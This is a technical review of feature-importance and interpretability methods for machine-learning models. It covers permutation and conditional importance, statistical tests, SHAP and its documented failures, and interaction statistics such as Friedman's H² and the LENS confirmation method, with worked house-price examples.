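Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing repeated features before the analysis. They also defend discounting shared information. If the aim is to measure each feature's unique contribution to a house price, the overlap between floor area and the number of rooms should lower both scores. This is reasonable when deciding whether to drop one column, but an analyst who sees two zeros may drop both columns and lose the information they share.

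### Scoring features in groups

Analysts usually score correlated features as a group. They either remove the whole group and refit the model, a method called *leave one group out*, or replace the group's values with a combination that is plausible given the other features. In the example above, refitting without the two area columns gives them a group score of 0.083, which is the whole predictive value of floor area.

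Single-feature scores can miss most of the importance of a correlated pair. In the ten-feature test, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a conditional score of about 0.033, or 0.066 in total. Treated as one block, they score twice the variance of $x_1 + x_2$, or about 0.63, which is more than the highest-scoring single feature, $x_{10}$, at 0.375. Hooker and Mentch note that single-feature scores do not determine the joint score, and say the most reliable check they know is to remove pairs of features and refit the model. With 14 features, as in their bicycle data, this means refitting for 91 pairs.

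Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the result. Natural groups include all measurements from one instrument or all columns derived from one survey question. A group score does not show which member matters, and a large group can score highly just because it contains many features.

In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), Verdinelli and Wasserman instead try to correct the single scores. They divide each feature's LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. For a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, so the linked pair again ties with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. For exact copies, however, this divides zero by zero, and for near-copies it divides one small, uncertain estimate by another.

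Borgonovo and colleagues also consider the importance a feature would have if it were independent of the others. They prove that ordinary shuffling of a perfect model gives exactly twice this quantity. Ordinary permutation importance can therefore estimate a sensible quantity, but doing so requires accurate predictions in regions without data.

The method of Du and colleagues converts the features into independent hidden factors, scores these factors, and passes their importance back to the original features. Each copy of floor area then scores 0.083, the full value of the shared information. Du and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the method can also give importance to irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones, which leads to many false discoveries.

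### Tests and confidence intervals

Ewald and colleagues describe a test by Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018). The analyst trains one model with a feature and one without it on part of the data, then compares their losses on each row of the rest. If the feature is useless to these models, each should have the smaller loss on about half the rows. A sign test, which counts how often each model does better, or the related Wilcoxon test then gives a p-value. The result applies only to these two fitted models, and a different training sample would produce different models.

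Williamson and colleagues estimate the population quantity instead, with a confidence interval based on cross-validation. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) explain in *Regional Explanations* that the two models can come from any learning algorithm, and that the inference is valid under regularity conditions. The usual normal approximation fails when a feature has no importance, because the ideal models with and without it are identical, so the difference in loss tends to zero on every row and its variance vanishes.

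Williamson and colleagues solve this by using separate parts of the data for the two models, which keeps the variance above zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found in their experiments that this extra split made the scores so variable that they left the method out of one plot, and they warn that it leads to far fewer discoveries. Verdinelli and Wasserman avoid the split by using Markov's inequality, a general bound that does not need a normal approximation.

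Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance, and they cite evidence that a simple t-test gives too many false positives when correlation is high. Better tests exist for conditional replacement. Watson and Wright (2021) compare the loss on each row before and after replacement, using a paired t-test or an exact permutation test. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) introduces a test that keeps its stated error rate in samples of any size. It compares two replacements for the feature, one based only on the other features and one that also uses the outcome.

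The analyst has to repeat the whole procedure on many splits of the data to see how importance varies between training samples. These splits share most of their training rows, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. *xplainfi* includes a correction for this and warns users who run fewer than ten splits.

Testing many features also produces false findings, about five for every 100 useless features tested at the 5% level. The package's developers suggest limiting the expected share of findings that are false in exploratory work, and the chance of any false finding in confirmatory work. Picking the ten features with the highest scores doesn't limit either of these.

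### Matching the measure to the question

Ewald and colleagues worked out what a nonzero score implies about the data. The table below gives their main results, where an ideal model is one with the lowest possible expected loss.

| Question about the feature | Measure | When a nonzero score means yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it related to the outcome at all? | Train on this feature alone | The model is ideal |
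| | Ordinary shuffling | Among rows with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the others |
| Does it add to all the others? | Conditional replacement | Always |
| | Refitting without it | Both models are ideal |
| Does it add to a chosen set of features? | Replacement conditional on that set | Given the set and the outcome, the feature is independent of the remaining ones |
| | Refitting on the set, with and without it | Both models are ideal |

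A score of zero is harder to interpret. Under squared error, an ideal model predicts only the average outcome given the features, so a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome scores zero. Zero rules out an association only if the model predicts the outcome's probabilities ideally and is scored by cross-entropy loss. With ordinary shuffling, the features must also be independent.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the entry for ordinary shuffling. They argue that an ideal model ignores any feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature changes no predictions and the score is zero. On this view, ordinary shuffling also detects whether a feature adds to all the others. In their bicycle data, the year scored zero under shuffling, conditional replacement and refitting, but not when they trained a model on the year alone.

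Ewald and colleagues give a counterexample in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real rows this prediction is always zero, so no model does better. But shuffling $x_1$ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

The assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others excludes this case, but near-copies caused the same problem in a model that Ewald and colleagues trained. Their linear regression, fitted to 7,000 simulated rows, included $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. Ordinary shuffling rated both features as relevant. The argument of Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore holds for a model that has learned to ignore useless features, which an analyst cannot confirm from the model's accuracy. Conditional replacement gave neither feature any importance,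 because a plausible new value for $x_1$ is almost equal to $x_2$ and the two terms still cancel.

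## Shapley values as importance scores

Two copies of a feature both score zero under conditional replacement and refitting, because each adds nothing once the other is present. Shapley values also count what a feature adds when other features are missing, so copies can share the credit. To compute Shapley values, the analyst has to decide what the model predicts when some inputs are missing.

### From a shared payoff to a prediction

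The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1951 to divide the earnings of players who cooperate. A *value function* $v(S)$ gives the amount that each subset $S$ of the players can earn without the rest. Suppose the players join one at a time and each receives the amount by which the total rises when she arrives. Her Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of arrival. With $p$ players in the set $F$, the value of player $j$ is

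$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $j$. Only this division satisfies all four of the following axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole gain from cooperating.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
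- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if a third game's payoffs are the sums of the payoffs in two others, so are its Shapley values.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It treats the features as players and one prediction as the payoff. To compute $v(S)$ for a row, SHAP keeps the row's values for the features in $S$, fills in the other features from the rest of the data, and averages the predictions. With marginal replacement, $v(S)$ is the partial dependence of $S$ at the row's values.

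House C has an area of 160 square metres and is nine kilometres from the centre. The average prediction for the three houses is 236.7. Fixing only the area at 160 raises the average to 370, fixing only the distance at nine lowers it to 178, and fixing both gives the house's own prediction of 242. Area therefore adds 133.3 if it comes before distance and 64 if it comes after, which averages 98.7. Distance adds −58.7 if it comes first and −128 if it comes second, which averages −93.3.

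| House | Prediction minus average | Area | Rooms | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −18.7 | −98.7 | 0 | 80.0 |
| B | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| C | 5.3 | 98.7 | 0 | −93.3 |
| Mean absolute value | | 65.8 | 0 | 62.2 |

The last row is the usual global ranking, which averages the sizes of the local values and ignores their signs:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

This score doesn't use the sale prices, so it measures a feature's influence on the predictions and not its value for accuracy.

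The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so the software usually has to approximate Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compared SHAP's output with exact values on a family of classifiers for which exact values can feasibly be calculated, and found little to no correlation. Better approximation could fix this mismatch, but the problems below affect exact values too.

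### How to fill in the missing features

Suppose a model predicts $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ is floor area in square metres, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table also contains $x_2$, the area in square feet, rescaled in the same way and therefore an exact copy. For a house with an area of 0.9 in data with an average of 0.5, the two ways of filling in missing features give these payoffs:

| Known features | None | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Both |
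|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With marginal replacement, $x_1$ adds 0.4 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. With conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.2, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

Both answers satisfy Shapley's axioms, so the axioms can't be used to decide which is right. In the conditional game, $x_2$ is not a null player, because knowing it changes the expected prediction. The axioms determine how to divide the payoffs of a given game, but the analyst has to choose the game.

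*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two papers for showing that conditional SHAP can give large values to completely irrelevant features. One is a 2020 paper by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who favour marginal replacement. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. A zero for $x_2$ would then suit their loan applicant, who gains nothing by changing it, and the equal split would suit their biologist, for whom two identical markers are equally informative. An auditor may also want to know whether predictions track gender in a model that doesn't use it. Marginal SHAP would always give gender a value of zero, while conditional SHAP can reveal the link. But conditional SHAP can't show whether a model uses gender or a perfect stand-in for it, because the values are the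 same in both cases.

Other critics doubt that any single version is correct. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) put several versions of Shapley explanations into one framework and give an example in which SHAP disagrees with integrated gradients, a related method that adds up a model's slopes between a baseline input and the input being explained. They say it is unclear which method is correct. Kumar and colleagues (2020) give simple cases in which SHAP values conflict with intuition. But intuition is a weak standard, since each answer for the copied feature is intuitive to some people.

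### A house worth 8.8 with a SHAP value of 448

As in permutation importance, marginal replacement makes the model extrapolate to impossible rows. Borgonovo and colleagues computed SHAP values for their regression with pairwise interactions on the Boston housing data. The entry they call house 63 had a market value of $8,800, and the model predicted $6,000, but the SHAP value of its property tax rate was $448,000.

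The efficiency axiom requires the values for house 63 to add up to the difference between 6.0 and the average prediction. The average prediction should be close to the average house value of 22.5, so the other features must contribute about −465 in total. Across the dataset, the values for access to highways ranged from about −400 to just under 10. When Borgonovo and colleagues looked at the predictions used to calculate the 448, they found several far outside the range of house values, including one of −1000, or minus one million dollars.

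The regression predicted held-out house values well, so its accuracy did not reveal the extrapolation problem. Extrapolation had little effect on the neural network and the random forest that Borgonovo and colleagues trained on the same data. Impossible rows also matter for oversight, because a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs can produce misleading results in an audit that relies on them.

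### What a value implies about nearby inputs

SHAP compares a house with the rest of the data, so its values don't show how the predicted price would change if the house changed a little. House B has a SHAP value of zero for area, yet ten more square metres would raise its predicted price from 250 to 270. House A has a value of −98.7 for area, and a larger area would raise its predicted price too.

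People do read the values that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. They prove that such inferences can't be reliable in general. In their setting, a user sees only the attributions for an input $x$. She wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$, for example whether the output rises or falls. Her *sensitivity* and *specificity* are the probabilities of a correct answer under each behaviour, taken for the worst model that shows it. The theorem states that

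$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

She can reach a sum of one by tossing a coin. The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Completeness* is the efficiency axiom. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

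The theorem also assumes that the data used to fill in missing features include values of feature $j$ outside the small interval around $x_j$. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

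The proof is easy to see with a single feature, whose SHAP value is $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the data. Suppose the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and $x$ is 0.1. Whatever shape the curve has between −0.1 and 0.3, raising or lowering it outside that interval changes the average. The SHAP value can therefore be set to any number without changing how the model behaves near $x$.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that attributions alone can't guarantee a correct answer but doesn't give the error rate for models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result. For the one-feature models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they show that at $x=1$ and for suitable baseline data, the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

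They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure the model's true behaviour. They then used the attributions to predict whether the output was higher on average after raising the feature than after lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better, but on images no method was much better than chance. This is good evidence about neural networks, but the experiments did not include tree ensembles.

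Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the input. If she tries $n$ random values, she never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

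With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features it takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach a probability above 90%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which Bilodeau and colleagues do not consider.

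### Features that logic rules out

Other negative theorems compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an *abductive explanation* if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

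One of their functions works like an alarm that sounds if its power is on and exactly two of its three sensors have tripped. Suppose the power is on and all three sensors have tripped. The alarm is then silent and would be silent without power too, so the power is irrelevant. Yet power has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 possible states, and in 3 of the 8 states where the power is on. Knowing that the power is on therefore raises the expected output, even though power makes no difference when all three sensors have tripped.

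Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. They also prove that for any odd number of features from three upwards, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. The proofs assume that all features and outputs are 0 or 1 and that every combination of feature values is equally likely. This makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same values, and the choice between them can't explain the results. They returned to the subject in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024).

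Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature has the largest value of all for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and across all functions the two problems occur on about 10% and 0.16% of inputs. Most of these functions did not come from training on data, so none of these percentages estimates how often SHAP misleads in practice.

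SHAP's supporters can also defend its score in the alarm example, because power does make the alarm more likely to sound in general, and the Shapley value measures that effect. SHAP is harder to defend in an example from the later magazine version of the article, *Explainability is Not a Game*. A model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban homes, seven for arts students from urban homes, and zero for everyone else.

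If an honours student of science from an urban home lost her honours status, her predicted number of activities would fall from one to zero, while no change to her subject or home would affect it. Her Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for her home and −0.5 for her subject. Honours status gets 0 because it lowers the average prediction in some orders of adding the features and raises it in others, and these effects cancel. If the model predicted two and three activities for the arts students instead of four and seven, honours status would rank first with 0.28, although nothing about honours students or science students would have changed.

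Later papers report similar failures in other kinds of model. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) covers features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) covers regression models, including those whose output can change only at a limited rate.

Amoukou and Brunel reach a related conclusion without using logic. Their example is a model that switches between two formulas:

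$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0\end{cases}$$

For a row with a negative $x_6$, the model does not use $x_3$. But whenever $x_6$ is among the missing features, SHAP fills in some positive values, for which the model uses the formula that includes $x_3$. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of $x_3$ is therefore proportional to $a_3(x_3 - \mathbb{E}[X_3])$ and is usually not zero. This is a fault if the reader wants to know what the model used for this row. The null-player axiom still ensures that a feature the model never uses gets zero, provided that the features are independent or the missing values are drawn from the marginal distribution.

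The problem in these examples is SHAP's choice of game, and Shapley's formula can still be used with a different one. Suppose $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Honours status then gets the whole value of 1, and in the alarm example each sensor gets a third and the power gets zero. Some of the critics have also looked for repairs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, set out to address the flaws, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue for keeping Shapley values under a new definition of SHAP scores. However, logical guarantees take a lot of computation for large models, and they normally cover every combination of feature values, including the impossible ones that cause problems for marginal replacement.

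### What the average hides

The global ranking would lose information even if nobody disputed the local values. In the house-price example, area's score of 65.8 comes from one large negative value, one large positive value and a zero. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft Research study of this problem, calls such rankings "makeshift" because SHAP was designed for single predictions. Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, also co-wrote the paper.

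Okeson and colleagues compared the mean absolute value with three other summaries of the same SHAP values:

- the range, from the lowest value to the highest;
- the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile;
- the share of rows in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute values.

They applied all four to two models. One used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict the risk of death. Age ranked first by mean absolute value in both models.

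In the Adult model, capital loss ranked only eighth by mean absolute Shapley value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain had a mean absolute value of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. The usual bar chart would therefore make capital gain look more important than hours worked, although for most people the model relies more on other features than on capital gain.

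In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range. The white cell count therefore matters for a sizeable group of patients, while a few outliers may explain the red cell count's large range. A mean can't distinguish these cases, because a moderate effect on everyone and a large effect on a few people can produce the same score.

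Another option is to define the game globally from the start. Amoukou and Brunel describe *Shapley effects*, for which $v(S)$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the features in $S$ explain. Adding a feature can never lower this share, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the outcome equals $x_1$, each feature gets a score of one half. Shapley effects describe the relationship between features and outcome, so they don't show which of the two features a particular model uses.

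### Uses that survive

SHAP values remain useful for debugging a particular model. The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used them to decide where to look, and then checked the data. One developer found a group of patients in the health data with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and suggested missing or mistyped values. Another noticed that capital gain in the census data ranked high on some summaries and low on others, and traced the difference to outliers. Neither discovery required the SHAP values to measure importance correctly. Similarly, the value of 448 for house 63 is useless as an explanation of its price, but it is a good reason to inspect the regression.

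The values are also easy to interpret when a model simply adds up separate functions of its features. With marginal replacement, the value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

which is the feature's own contribution compared with its average. No other feature affects it, and no impossible combination can distort it. Its sign still doesn't show what a small change would do, but a plot of $f_j$ does. Most of the difficulties in this section arise when a model contains interactions, because the credit for a joint effect then has to go to single features.

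## Interaction statistics and false interactions

An interaction statistic measures the joint effect of two features directly, with one number for each pair. Ten features form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so analysts use these numbers to decide which pairs to plot or add as terms to a simpler model.

### Measuring departure from additivity

Two features do not interact in a model if their joint effect is the sum of two separate effects:

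$$F(a,b) = c + \alpha(a) + \beta(b)$$

Here $F$ is the pair's partial dependence surface, with the first feature set to $a$ and the second to $b$. The separate effects $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can have any shape. An interaction is any departure from this form. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a small table of average predictions as an example:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Effect of raising $x_2$ |
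|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 70 | 130 | 60 |

If the last prediction were 90 instead of 130, raising $x_2$ would add 20 in every row and there would be no interaction.

To isolate the interaction, subtract from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. The row means are 110, 100 and 100, the column means are 86.7 and 120, and the overall mean is 103.3. The first cell becomes 100 − 110 − 86.7 + 103.3 = 6.7, and the whole table becomes:

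| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | −13.3 | 13.3 |

With equal weights, the average of the squared residuals is 88.9. This is the *interaction energy*, $D$. The *main-effect energy*, $M$, is the variance of the row means plus the variance of the column means, or 22.2 + 277.8 = 300. Friedman's $H^2$, the square of the H-statistic, is the interaction's share of the surface's total variation:

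$$H^2 = \frac{D}{M + D} = \frac{1}{1 + M/D} = \frac{88.9}{388.9} \approx 0.23$$

Friedman and Popescu's original version adds up the same quantities over the rows of the data instead of the cells of a grid. With each partial dependence function shifted to have a mean of zero, it is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i}\big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_{i} F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})}$$

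The two versions can differ a lot when features are correlated. For area and distance in the house-price model, a grid of all nine combinations of the three areas and three distances gives an $H^2$ of 0.058. The three actual houses give 1.95, although a share cannot exceed 1. The larger houses are also more remote, so the two main effects nearly cancel in the joint predictions of 218, 250 and 242, which leaves little variation in the denominator. Three rows are an extreme case, but the same cancellation can make $H^2$ too large in any table with correlated features.

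Even when the statistic stays between 0 and 1, its size is hard to interpret. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is unclear which values count as high or low, and that the statistic inherits the extrapolation problem of partial dependence.

### Why H² misranks pairs

$H^2$ depends only on the ratio of $M$ to $D$, so strong main effects can hide an interaction. Suppose the coefficient of area in the house-price formula were 1 instead of 3. The interaction term would be the same, but the weaker main effect of area would raise the grid version of $H^2$ from 0.058 to 0.13.

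Pairs of useless features cause a worse problem. A model fitted to noisy data contains traces of interaction between features that have no effect on the outcome. These features also have almost no main effects in the model, so the pair's $H^2$ can be close to 1. Gao and Sun construct an example with four independent features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true function is $10x_1 + x_1x_2$, and the fitted model adds a small error, $\varepsilon x_3x_4$. The true pair has $D = 1$ and $M = 100$, so its $H^2$ is 1/101. The spurious pair has $D = \varepsilon^2$ and $M = 0$, so its $H^2$ is exactly 1. More data can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, but $H^2$ still ranks the spurious pair first.

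Two earlier papers ran into false interactions on the same simulated function,

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}$$

In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) simulated data with ten independent features, uniform between 0 and 1. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, and the last five features have no effect on the response. They then fitted boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. To their surprise, the two highest H-statistics belonged to pairs of irrelevant features, $x_8$ with $x_9$ and $x_7$ with $x_{10}$. Their own measure, which ranked $(x_1, x_2)$ first, calculates how much the spread of one feature's partial dependence curve changes with the other feature. But it ignores direction, so it misses an interaction that reverses a feature's effect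 without changing its size.

Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, fitted a random forest to 1,000 rows from the same function. The H-statistic was high for the true pair, but also for many pairs of the five useless features. They then dropped the denominator and took the square root of the numerator, which put the statistic in the same units as the outcome. This removed most of the false interactions.

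Correlation created another false interaction that this change did not remove. Inglis and colleagues replaced $x_5$ with $0.3x_5 + 0.7x_4$, which raised its correlation with $x_4$ to about 0.92. The forest then showed a moderate interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$, although the function only adds their effects. They attribute this to bias in the partial dependence curves. A forest's predictions can't fall outside the range of the training outcomes, which flattens the curves. Correlated features make this bias worse.

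Inglis and colleagues recommend checking every high interaction score against a plot of the two-feature surface. In their model of cervical cancer risk, the number of past sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners had a moderate score, but the surface was flat. The score can also be noisy when analysts compute it from a small sample. The number of predictions grows with the square of the number of rows, so Inglis and colleagues used only 30 randomly chosen rows for this model.

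Gao and Sun measured the effect of the denominator of $H^2$ on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds for each. They scored each ranking by its top-15 recall, the share of all true pairs that appear among the 15 highest-ranked pairs. On boosted trees, $H^2$ had a recall of 0.48. Ranking pairs in the same models by interaction energy alone raised this to 0.88, compared with 0.87 for TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley scores from the structure of the trees. Of the false pairs in the $H^2$ top 15, 88% consisted of two irrelevant features.

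They also compared true pairs with false pairs from the same run. The energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of these comparisons. $H^2$ reversed the order in 7.5% of those correctly ranked comparisons. In the reversed comparisons, the median $M/D$ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one. These ratios correspond to $H^2$ values of 0.0014 and 0.0096, so the false pair scores about seven times as high.

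*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) supports this result with a separate test. It trained models on simulated functions of eight features and measured the share of true interactions among the top $k$ pairs, where $k$ is the number of true interactions. For $H^2$ the share was 1.00 on random forests, 0.54 on boosted trees and 0.15 on neural networks. Three other interaction scores ranked the true pairs first on every type of model they covered, so the models had learned the interactions that $H^2$ missed. There is therefore a strong case for dropping the denominator, but the near-tie with TreeSHAP gives little reason to prefer the energy over other unnormalised scores.

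### Shapley interaction scores

The Shapley approach measures how the payoff of two features together differs from the sum of their separate gains. For a model with only two features this is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

For house C, the payoffs in thousands of dollars were 242 with both area and distance known, 370 with only area, 178 with only distance and 236.7 with neither. The interaction score is therefore 242 − 370 − 178 + 236.7 = −69.3, which means the predicted price is 69,300 dollars lower than the two separate effects would imply. SHAP assigns half of this to each feature, so area's Shapley value is 98.7 rather than the 133.3 it adds on its own. With more than two features, the score averages the same four-payoff difference over subsets of the other features.

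These scores explain one prediction, but averaging their absolute values over many rows gives a global ranking of pairs. They have no denominator that could inflate the score of a pair of useless features. Like ordinary SHAP values, they usually rely on marginal replacement and therefore on predictions for impossible rows. The choice of score also matters, since two other Shapley interaction scores, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap, had a recall of only 0.72 and 0.56 in the tests by Gao and Sun.

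A Shapley interaction score also doesn't show how two features interact. Oh compares two models, each with two independent features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first model returns 1 if at least one feature exceeds 0.5. For an input where both do, the second feature is redundant. The other model returns 1 only if both features exceed 0.5. For an input where only the first does, the low second feature prevents the first from having any effect. The score is −0.25 in both cases (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 for the first model and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 for the other).

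Oh separates such cases by comparing a feature's effect alone with its effect in context, and checking whether the remaining features can produce the lost effect by themselves. On fitted models, this correctly identified about three-quarters of cases of each kind. Applying the same rules to a full set of Shapley scores worked about as well, so the full set contains information that a single pair score doesn't show.

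### Testing whether a second model learns the same pattern

A ranking doesn't show where the real interactions end. A fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features, because it also fits noise. Gao and Sun propose keeping a pair only if a second model, trained on different rows, learns the same interaction. Their method, LENS, has four steps:

1. Split the rows into three parts and train a discovery model on the first and a confirmation model on the second, using the same learning algorithm.
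2. For every pair, compute the table of residuals from the discovery model and rank the pairs by interaction energy.
3. Use the third part to compute the same tables from the confirmation model.
4. Keep a pair if the confirmation model reproduces enough of the discovery model's pattern.

If $r_D$ and $r_C$ are the two residual tables, and $\langle r_D, r_C\rangle$ is the average of their cell-by-cell products, the reproduced share is

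$$\theta = \frac{\langle r_D, r_C\rangle}{\langle r_D, r_D\rangle}$$

Suppose the discovery model gives the example table above. If the confirmation model gives residuals of half the size in the same pattern, $\theta$ is 0.5. If its table has the unusually large effect of $x_2$ in the first row instead of the third, the interaction is just as strong but $\theta$ is −0.5. The noise in the two models is independent, so it cancels on average when the tables are multiplied.

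Errors that both models share do not cancel. Suppose two features are each −1 or 1 and the true function is $ax_1 + bx_2$. A tree with three leaves that splits on $x_2$ only where $x_1 = 1$ contains the interaction $\tfrac{b}{2}x_1x_2$, and a tree trained on new data can repeat the same mistake. LENS therefore also requires a minimum strength, where strength is the square root of the energy. The reproduced part must be significantly larger than each of the following:

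- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model;
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions.

The last requirement matters most when the data contain no interactions. Without it, LENS reported an average of 403 interacting pairs for neural networks trained on purely additive data with 50 features.

Gao and Sun applied the method to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, which form 36 pairs. The strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and in one split the confirmation model reproduced 78% of it. Most of this interaction came from new cars of a single brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. The interaction between a car's age and its region ranked fourth on average over five splits,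 so a ranking by strength alone would have kept it, but no confirmation model reproduced more than 21% of it. Each model had learned its own regional corrections for new cars, from a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region.

They also compared LENS with four other ways of choosing pairs:

- **H² with refits** retrains the model 100 times on outcomes simulated without interactions, to learn how large $H^2$ gets by chance.
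- **iLOCO** extends the leave-one-covariate-out method to pairs. It compares the losses of models trained without one feature, without the other and without both.
- **DIAMOND** trains a model on the features and their knockoffs, and uses the synthetic copies to judge which interactions are real.
- **FAST** ranks pairs as possible additions to an additive model. In this comparison, the loss on validation data decided how many to keep, up to 20.

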